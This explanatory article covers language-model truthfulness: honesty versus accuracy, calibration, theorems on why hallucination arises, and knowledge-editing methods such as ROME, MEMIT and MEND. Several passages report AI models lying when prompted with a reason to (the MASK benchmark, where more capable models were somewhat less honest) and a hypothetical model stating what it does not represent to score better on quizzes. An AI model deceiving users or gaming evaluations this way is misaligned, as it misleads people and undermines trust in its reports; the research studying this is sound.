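# Making language models truthful: patches, new architectures and new training objectives

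## What truthfulness means for a language model, and where one can intervene

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. The models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also give false answers in the same fluent, assured tone, and a reader who doesn't already know the answer usually can't tell them apart. Researchers trying to reduce false answers disagree about where to intervene. Some correct a finished model or check its output, some change where the model stores facts, and some change what training rewards.

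Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination, though they disagree about whether the model must also state it with confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the word for confident errors, so that a wrong date with a suitable hedge would count as a hypothesis for the reader to check.

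### How a model is made, and how it answers

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, they feed a neural network text from across the internet, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The quantity that training raises or lowers is called the training objective. In pretraining, it is the next-word loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, points out that nothing in this text labels statements as true or false.

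Facts get into the weights anyway, since they help with prediction. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) showed this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* with T5, a Google model that learned by filling gaps in text. In their example, the model fills in several missing words in a sentence about President Franklin Roosevelt that still includes the date January 1882. After some further training on questions, it can answer when Roosevelt was born without consulting a document. Researchers call facts stored in the weights parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts that the model looks up.

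Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions until post-training teaches it to. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The reward may come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check where one exists, as in mathematics and programming. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of openly released models, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning among their post-training steps. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, another 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and 45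 billion in post-training, which is less than one percent of the pretraining total.

In *Towards More Truthful LLMs*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Mitchell (2023) described the hope that a model can learn what is true and false from pretraining, then learn from post-training to output only what is true. But he warned that human raters reward answers they like, and that it is much easier for them to decide whether they like an answer than whether it is accurate.

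The finished model writes its answer one token at a time. Given the words "Napoleon was born on", it outputs a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. If the procedure picks "July", the model continues a sentence that already contains the wrong month. Kalai and colleagues think it is a mistake to blame falsehoods on this procedure, because their statistical explanation of errors doesn't depend on it and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

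People rarely use a model on its own, though. The *International AI Safety Report* gives ChatGPT as an example, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Any of these can change the answer the user receives.

### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a model for Napoleon's date of birth, which is 15 August 1769. Here are four cases.

| The model's answer | What the model represents internally | Truthful? | Honest? |
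|---|---|---|---|
| "15 August 1769" | 15 August 1769 | Yes | Yes |
| "15 August 1768" | 15 August 1768 | No | Yes |
| "15 August 1768" | 15 August 1769 | No | No |
| "I don't know" | No date | Yes | Yes |

A sincere mistake and a knowing falsehood can be worded identically, so one has to look inside the model, or at how it answers on other occasions, to tell them apart.

Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, whatever the model represents internally. Honesty means not asserting what the model itself represents as false, so an honest model can still be mistaken. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) drew this distinction in arguing for holding AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than people hold each other to. It defined AI "lies" as falsehoods that are "actively selected for", which leaves open whether a machine has beliefs. In a call for research projects, lead author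 Owain Evans gave the example of a system that represents the Earth as flat. The system is honest but untruthful if it outputs "the Earth is flat", and truthful but dishonest if it outputs "the Earth is round" because that scores better on science quizzes.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses *S* for the model's statement, *B* for its belief and *T* for the truth. Honesty fails when *S* ≠ *B*, and accuracy, in the paper's sense, fails when *B* ≠ *T*. Truthfulness fails when a definite statement has *S* ≠ *T*. If *S* = *B* and *B* = *T*, then *S* = *T*, so a model that is both honest and accurate is truthful. An untruthful answer must therefore involve a false belief, a statement that misreports the belief, or both. These failures need different repairs, and much of the argument over methods is about which is more common.

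It is less clear what *B* is for a program. Evans asked whether GPT-3 knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no". Ren and colleagues stipulate that a model has a belief only if it answers consistently when they ask a neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. Before the neutral questions, they give the model a prompt that supplies a reason to deviate from its belief, such as a request for text in which a false figure would be useful. They count the resulting statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but they don't count evasion. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and somewhat less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones,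 but they show that greater accuracy doesn't always come with greater honesty.

"I don't know" is an abstention, or refusal to answer. Evans counts abstention as compatible with truthfulness. If it weren't, only an all-knowing system could meet the standard. But if the model represents the date and still outputs "I don't know", it makes a false statement about itself, and both yeses in the table's last row become noes. It could abstain without making a false statement by outputting "I won't answer that".

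A model that abstains from every question would also be perfectly truthful, but useless. Partly for this reason, *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) defines honesty more broadly, as answering the questions the model knows and admitting ignorance on the rest. By that standard, the sincere mistake in the table is also a failure of honesty, because the model should have abstained. The paper also measures over-caution, the share of questions that a model could once answer and now declines. The narrower definition seems preferable here because it distinguishes a model that is wrong from one whose output contradicts its own representation, but anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

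A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. The table has no column for calibration because it can't be measured from a single answer.

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

The confidence may be explicit ("I'm 80% sure") or implicit in the model's probabilities. Implicit confidence in a claim is the total probability of all the answers that express it. In Mitchell's example, a model puts probability 0.5 on the answer "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London", so its confidence that the capital of France is Paris is 0.9.

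A well-calibrated model can still make many false statements. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches confidence 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but lacks what they call discrimination, because its confidence gives no help in picking out the wrong answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a pretrained model with a suitable kind of calibration must hallucinate at some rate on arbitrary facts.

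### Three places to act

Say that a deployed model keeps giving 1768 as the year of Napoleon's birth. What could its developer do?

One option is a patch, which corrects the finished model or the system around it without changing the design or the general training objective. The developer might edit the weights that produce the date, or fine-tune the model on a few sentences that contain the correct date. The developer could also steer the model by slightly changing its internal activations while it answers. Or the developer could leave the model itself unchanged, use retrieval to place an encyclopedia article before the question, and have a second program check the date before the user reads it. Much of this is ordinary maintenance. The *International AI Safety Report* describes developers updating deployed systems through continued fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts, which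 avoids another round of pretraining.

An architectural change comes earlier, before training, and concerns where the model stores facts or how they reach the output. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built small models of this kind and happen to use Napoleon as their example. Before training, they have another model go through the text, pull out specific facts as entries of the form (entity, relation) → value, and insert a database lookup wherever such a fact occurs. The model they then train learns to write the lookup. When it reaches the birth date it emits a special token and a query for Napoleon's date of birth, the database returns the value, and the model carries on from there. A wrong year is now most likely a wrong entry, which the developer can find and correct without touching the weights. (It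 could also come from a bad query, or from a query that matches the wrong entry.)

A new training objective changes what training rewards on every question, rather than targeting the error about Napoleon. In the example from OpenAI's post, which uses the common practice of grading by accuracy alone, a guess at an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model scores better on average by guessing. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guess has an expected score of about −0.99, and abstaining becomes the better choice. Whether this helps with Napoleon depends on why the model gets him wrong. If it was guessing, it may learn to abstain. If it is confident in 1768, rewarding it for admitting uncertainty won't help, because it has no uncertainty to admit. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more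 knowledge will remove them.

Patches and new objectives can use the same training methods, so the distinction depends on what the developer specifies. Fine-tuning that targets a list of known falsehoods is a patch, however long the list, because the developer knows which answers should change. A general reward for truth is a new objective, even when developers apply it only briefly to an existing model, because they specify only how to score an answer to any question.

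Under the rule, Yang and colleagues' method belongs with the new objectives because it doesn't target particular falsehoods. Although they fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on a list of 8,000 trivia questions, they set out to raise a general quantity. It is 1 when the model correctly answers a question it knows or abstains on one it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. In one version, they sample ten answers to each question and, where too few are right, replace the training answer with an admission of ignorance.

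Retrieval is a patch when developers add a search step to a finished model, and an architectural change when they train a model from scratch to depend on lookups. Zhao and colleagues do the latter, but also exclude the looked-up values from the next-word loss, so that training no longer pushes the model to memorise them. Their design is therefore both a new architecture and a new objective, and crediting the results to only one of these would be artificial. Developers can also combine separate methods. Mitchell reported that training a model on automated rankings of factual accuracy could be combined with a patch to the way the model picks its words.

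Yona and colleagues instead sort these remedies by whether they act during training or while the model is answering. This division is reasonable for engineering, but it groups fine-tuning a model to correct one fact, such as Napoleon's birthday, with rewarding truth in general, and people expect very different things from the two.

### What the disagreement turns on

Which interventions can work depends partly on whether models already hold the truths they fail to state. If the weights contain 1769 but the model outputs 1768, a method that reads or steers its internal state may be able to recover the right date, and so may a reward for honest reporting. If the weights don't contain the right date, someone has to supply it. Researchers usually investigate this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Mitchell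 was cautiously optimistic in 2023, citing work by Burns and colleagues in which probes matched or beat the answers models gave when asked directly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models and found that common methods give no reliable direction for truth that transfers, and in some settings do worse than asking the model directly.

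An out-of-distribution test checks whether a fix also works on kinds of questions that nobody used to build it. Evans suggested training a model on one set of topics and testing it on another, and passed on a more specific version from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In Christiano's version, researchers train a model that translates German, Spanish and French into English to answer honestly about German and Spanish, then test whether it also answers honestly about French. A method that claims to make a model truthful in general has to pass such tests, but a patch meant only to correct Napoleon's birthday doesn't.

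The remaining dispute is over what has made deployed models more truthful. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the gains on plain factual questions have come from adding more facts to models, and much less from models getting better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. This is hard for outsiders to check, because a company may change the training data, the rewards, the search tool and the filters all at once in a new version. As the *International AI Safety Report* points out, outsiders also know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

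## Why a model trained on true text still says false things

The simplest explanation for false answers is that the training text contains them. People write online that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that learns to predict what people write will predict that too. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have a high likelihood under the training text. Next-word training rewards the model for producing them. Other errors come from failing to learn the text well enough. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Better training on the same objective should remove the arithmetic error but make the knuckle error more likely.

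### Falsehoods copied from people

To measure this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. A human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions in a sample. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, scored 58%. This overstates how well the model did, because the test counts "No comment" as true. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

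Surprisingly, the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Part of this could be an artefact of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which could make that model look worse than the smaller versions. But GPT-Neo/J showed a similar trend, even though Lin and colleagues hadn't filtered the questions against it. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. So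 the problem seems to be the misconceptions more than the wording of the questions.

What Lin and colleagues found about model size in 2021 is best read as a result about models that only imitate text, not as a general rule. They later added results for newer models, including OpenAI's WebGPT, which searches the web, and InstructGPT, which learns from human feedback. These models did better, which Lin and colleagues credit to the new mechanisms in each, though the best was still far behind the human participant. They had also expected larger models to benefit more from truthful prompts and fine-tuning.

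### Errors without any false text

A pretrained model would make things up even if its training text contained no falsehoods, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) that follows their 2025 paper. Its main idea is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If a model can't tell a true birthday from a false one, it will generate false ones.

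To make this precise, they take a set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide it into valid texts *V*, which include "I don't know", and errors *E*. The training text contains no errors. They then define a classification problem called "is it valid?". Half of the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

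Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Their Theorem 1 then relates the errors the model generates to the mistakes it makes as a classifier:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

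- The error rate is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of examples in the "is it valid?" problem that the model labels wrongly.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones.
- δ (delta) is the gap between how often the model's own output lands above the 1/|*E*| threshold and how often real text does.

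Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem by considering the two ways the classifier can misclassify a text. If it accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the examples, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. If it rejects valid texts that make up a fraction *q* of real text, those texts make up *q*/2 of the examples. The model must then assign a total probability within δ of *q* to texts below the threshold. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total and errors account for the rest.

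The theorem holds for any model, but its bound is informative only when δ is small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. It means the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies of the text it imitates, whereas calibration as defined in the previous section compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If too much of the model's output were above the threshold, scaling down the probabilities of all those texts by a common factor would lower the next-word loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should learn to make it.

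### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict another. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. Suppose that six of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, two give a local politician's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different people known only from their obituaries. Two of the ten examples are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

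Facts that the model has seen only once help predict its errors because they indicate what share of new examples will concern people it has never seen. If we pick one of the ten examples at random, the chance that the other nine don't mention that person is exactly 20%. The next example is in much the same position, so about 20% of new examples should concern people the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. The model can memorise the two obituaries, but it goes wrong on these unseen people.

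For birthdays, the full bound in Theorem 3, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and δ = 0, each of the two middle terms takes off about half a percentage point, leaving a floor of about 19%. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. With only a million examples, the floor drops below 8%, because the singleton rate is then a less certain guide to what is missing.

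The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also gives a method that comes close to the floor. It memorises every answer in the training data. For a person not in that data, it abstains as often as the text would and otherwise picks a date at random. This explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. A calibrated model learns how often people abstain, but it should abstain when it hasn't learned the answer.

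The result builds on an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala about models that generate statements unprompted and have no option to abstain. They call facts that appear once in the training data "monofacts". Their lower bound on the hallucination rate is the monofact rate minus miscalibration and two small corrections. It assumes that, after training, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. Their example is who ate what for lunch, and where. If people eat predictably, a model can learn their habits and may hallucinate less. Kalai and Vempala also prove a weaker bound that assumes less about probabilities, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that this bound's error term grows with the size of the training corpus, so the bound is uninformative for a large enough corpus.

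### Capitals and invented references

Training text repeats every country's capital many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

By the same reasoning, models should do well on references to books and articles. Publishing is meant to draw attention to work, so a title tends to appear on the author's web page, in a CV, in indexes and in other people's bibliographies. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. The singleton rate can't explain them, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a poor model of the data. They point out that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training text. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested that limited capacity might be a cause, since the weights must store much else besides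 titles.

Theorem 1 covers this case too, because a model that represents the data badly also misclassifies it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so "her mind" is as likely after "He" as after "She". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Current models have a milder form of this problem when counting letters, because they process text as tokens instead of letters.

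For references, though, "a poor model" is closer to a category than a tested explanation. The theorem shows that a bad representation would cause errors, but not that it is the cause of invented titles.

### Testing the link

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier bound by controlling how often facts appear in the training data. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once (the monofact rate) rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows hallucination to stay below the monofact rate here because miscalibration also rose.

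They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from Google's T5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, on made-up biographies. Data with fewer monofacts again led to less hallucination. Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated a model by repeating a random 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucination by roughly 40%. They think the repetition makes the model more likely to produce facts it has learned with high confidence and less likely to produce facts it hasn't.

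This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size in current models. The four transformers date from 2019, and the GPT-2 models improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early in training. Repeating examples near the end made the models worse. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may produce the repeated facts where nobody wants them. The journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the paper's reviewers, so the paper isn't an entirely independent check.

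### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorems of Kalai and colleagues don't make false statements inevitable. A model that gives the birthdays it has seen and abstains on all the others makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, δ for this model is about 0.2 in the 20% example, which cancels the floor on its error rate. The model is miscalibrated in the sense that it no longer imitates how often people state a birthday, but it could still report accurate confidence when a user asks.

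Post-training can move a model in this direction. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4, which show worse calibration after reinforcement learning. They think their theory suggests this pattern, though the curves come from a multiple-choice exam and measure a different kind of calibration. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but they think accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

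Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat the truth as a function *f* that assigns one correct output to every possible input, and a language model as a computable function that learns from examples of *f*. They then use diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every state that a model can reach in training and every possible input, then define *f* so that its output for the first input differs from the first state's output, its output for the second input differs from the second state's, and so on. Every state is therefore wrong on at least one input, and a variation on the argument makes every state wrong on infinitely many inputs.

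The two results start from different assumptions.

| | Kalai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model, but the floor is high only for calibrated ones | Any computable model that learns only from input–output examples |
| The truth | Facts that follow no pattern | A computable function constructed to defeat the model |
| Result | A minimum error rate | Some errors, at no particular rate |
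| Ways out | Abstaining on unknown facts | Never answering an unseen question, or using outside information |

Xu and colleagues prove that no model can be right about every computable function by defining the correct answers to differ from the model's own. Answering questions about birthdays doesn't require such a model. Xu and colleagues also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply to systems that retrieve facts from a database. The result is still a reason not to trust a model's unaided answers on problems that need more computation than it can perform, such as some in logic.

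Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that models must hallucinate but deny that this explains the errors people meet in practice. That seems the right way to read the inevitability proofs, since even if a model has to be wrong about infinitely many inputs, users may almost never type any of them. Suzuki, He and colleagues also observe that another such proof, by Banerjee and colleagues, is essentially a diagonal argument too, although it relies on the halting problem (no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop).

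### What each position takes from the diagnosis

Supporters of patches can point out that the floor applies to a model before anyone has corrected it. Kalai and Vempala conclude that good predictors may need post-training to reduce hallucination about facts that appear once in the training data. They also cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities, its internal activations or its answers to further questions. If developers can detect a guess, they can block it before it reaches the user. Inserting missing facts one at a time looks less promising, because the facts that lead to hallucinations are obscure and very numerous.

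The main argument for a new architecture comes from invented references, because the model gets titles wrong even when the training text has the right ones, often many times over. Kalai and Vempala think their analysis justifies consulting a database while the model writes, even one built solely from the training text. A database can't supply a birthday that nobody recorded, but a failed lookup would show that the fact is missing.

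Those who want a new training objective blame the next-word loss for false statements. It rewards the model for repeating a common myth, and for giving a date where people usually give one, even if the model has no way to determine the correct one. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with objectives other than imitating web text was more promising than scaling up models alone. Kalai and colleagues add that later training often fails to remove guessing because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and they propose stating the penalty for errors in each question.

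## The case for patching: correcting individual facts in the weights

Facts change after a model finishes training, and some of what it learned was already wrong. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell compares correcting a model with debugging ordinary software. A programmer can fix a bug in the source code, but nobody knows which of a language model's billions of weights to adjust when it names the wrong prime minister. Retraining is slow and expensive, and Mitchell thinks a model with many users could need hundreds to thousands of updates a day. Researchers in knowledge editing therefore try to correct single facts directly in the weights.

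Patching would correct errors that a model makes confidently, such as dating Napoleon's birth to 1768. Rewarding the model for admitting uncertainty leaves these errors in place. A developer who knows the right year shouldn't have to wait for the next training run to supply it. In his doctoral dissertation, *From Pre-Trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems*, Mitchell (2024) reports that such updates are possible with minimal damage to unrelated knowledge.

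*LOKI* (2026), which proposes an editing method, names three properties that an editor should have. Reliability means that the model gives the new fact when asked. Generalizability means that it can also use the fact, so a model with Napoleon's birth year corrected to 1769 should give his age at Waterloo as 45, not 46. Locality means that everything else, including Josephine's birthday, stays the same.

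### Finding the layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation, to see how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered.

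Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Restoring only a feed-forward module's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

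### The smallest change that stores a new fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats one of these modules as a store of keys and values. The module's second weight matrix, *W*, maps a key *k*, which is a vector that encodes the subject, to a value *Wk*, which encodes information about that subject. ROME changes a fact in three steps.

1. Compute the key. The editor runs the model on short random texts that end in "Napoleon" and averages the vectors that reach *W* at the last token of the name.
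2. Find the new value. The editor searches for a vector *v* that would make the model complete "Napoleon was born in" with "1769" if the module returned it. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Napoleon is a", so that he remains an emperor.
3. Change *W* so that it returns *v* for *k* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

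Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- *v* − *Wk* is the correction, the difference between the value the editor wants and the one that the module returns now.
- *C* summarises the other keys in the store, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Its inverse steers the change away from directions that many other keys use.
- The denominator scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly *v* for *k*.

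The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

In a two-dimensional store where *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, every key returns itself. Suppose an editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this to *W* gives an edited matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

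| Key | Value before | Value after | Value after, if *C* protects (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with the edited key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.6, 0.8), some overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so it receives 0.6 of the correction and now returns (0, 1.4). If this key stored a related fact, the edit has disturbed that fact. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) hypothesizes that such correlations inside the model are the main source of an edit's side effects.

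The last column shows the extreme case in which nearly all the other keys lie along (0.6, 0.8). *C* then keeps the change away from that direction, but the edit disturbs (0, 1) instead. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more directions for an edit that avoid the other keys, though every earlier edit adds another key to protect.

ROME computes the key from the subject alone, so some overlap is unavoidable. Napoleon's birth date, birthplace and wives all share practically the same key, and the edit replaces the value the model uses to recall them. The main safeguard, the penalty in the second step, covers only one kind of sentence.

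The same group's next method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once. It spreads the changes over several layers (six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights) and calculates the changes for all the new facts together. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), it handles 100 times as many edits as other approaches. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 edits to GPT-J took about nine hours, or just over three seconds each.

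*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell et al., 2021) presents MEND, which edits a fact without first locating where the model stores it. Ordinary fine-tuning on a corrected answer computes a gradient, which gives an adjustment for every weight. MEND trains small networks on practice edits to turn this gradient into a more selective change. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is one column times one row, so with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix the small network can work with 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Mitchell told Stanford HAI that MEND had reliably edited a model with more than 10 billion weights. He also said that updates start to conflict when there are many of them, and that a model edited to name Rishi Sunak as prime minister may not infer who the prime minister's wife is.

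### From invented facts to real errors

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. False statements test an editing method fairly because the model is unlikely to produce them before the edit. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The results for GPT-2 XL, in percent, come from inserting 7,500 of these statements one at a time.

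| Method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Facts about similar subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After the MEND edit about Curie, the model also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the field of medicine. The ROME edit didn't cause this error. But Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale use. They also warn that a successfully edited model will still generate plausible new claims that are likely to be false.

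Developers want to fix errors that models actually make, but many editing tests don't check whether the model gets a fact wrong before editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common editing datasets before any editing. To build a better test, HalluEditBench, they turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions with a single right answer and collected those that each of three models got wrong, more than 12,000 per model. They then tested seven editing methods on about 2,000 of these errors for each model.

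One type of fine-tuning had scored almost 100% on the older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the real errors on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's score fell similarly. ROME did better than MEMIT, but the two best methods did not change the original weights. One put the correct fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, kept corrections in a separate codebook.

The edits also did poorly on questions other than the original one. Every method except prompting left the models at best slightly better, and sometimes worse, at answering the same question in another form, such as multiple choice. Huang and colleagues also asked about other facts about the same subject, for example who runs OpenAI after an edit changing who its chief scientist is. With all but two of the methods, fewer than 40% of these answers stayed the same on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. ROME uses one key per subject, which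 would help explain its low score. The measure is somewhat harsh, though, because it counts any changed answer as damage, even if the old answer was wrong.

The one clear advantage of editing the weights was that corrections better withstood pushback from users. When a user repeatedly told the model that its corrected answer was wrong, facts supplied through the prompt or the codebook held up badly. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, facts inserted into the weights with ROME or MEMIT held up almost as well after ten such challenges as at the start.

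### Facts that should change too

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence change as well. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits, with questions about what should and shouldn't change after each one.

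For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, they check whether

- the brother now has Prince as a sibling;
- the model can give the profession of Prince's sibling;
- it can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- the edit carries over to his full name, Prince Roger Nelson;
- his existing sister is still his sister, and his mother is still his mother.

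They tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of these checks. Larger models handled the consequences better. Edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, but it also left a lot of room for improvement.

HalluEditBench supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues asked models questions that needed up to six steps of reasoning, such as where OpenAI's chief scientist was born. Most editing methods made the models worse at answering them.

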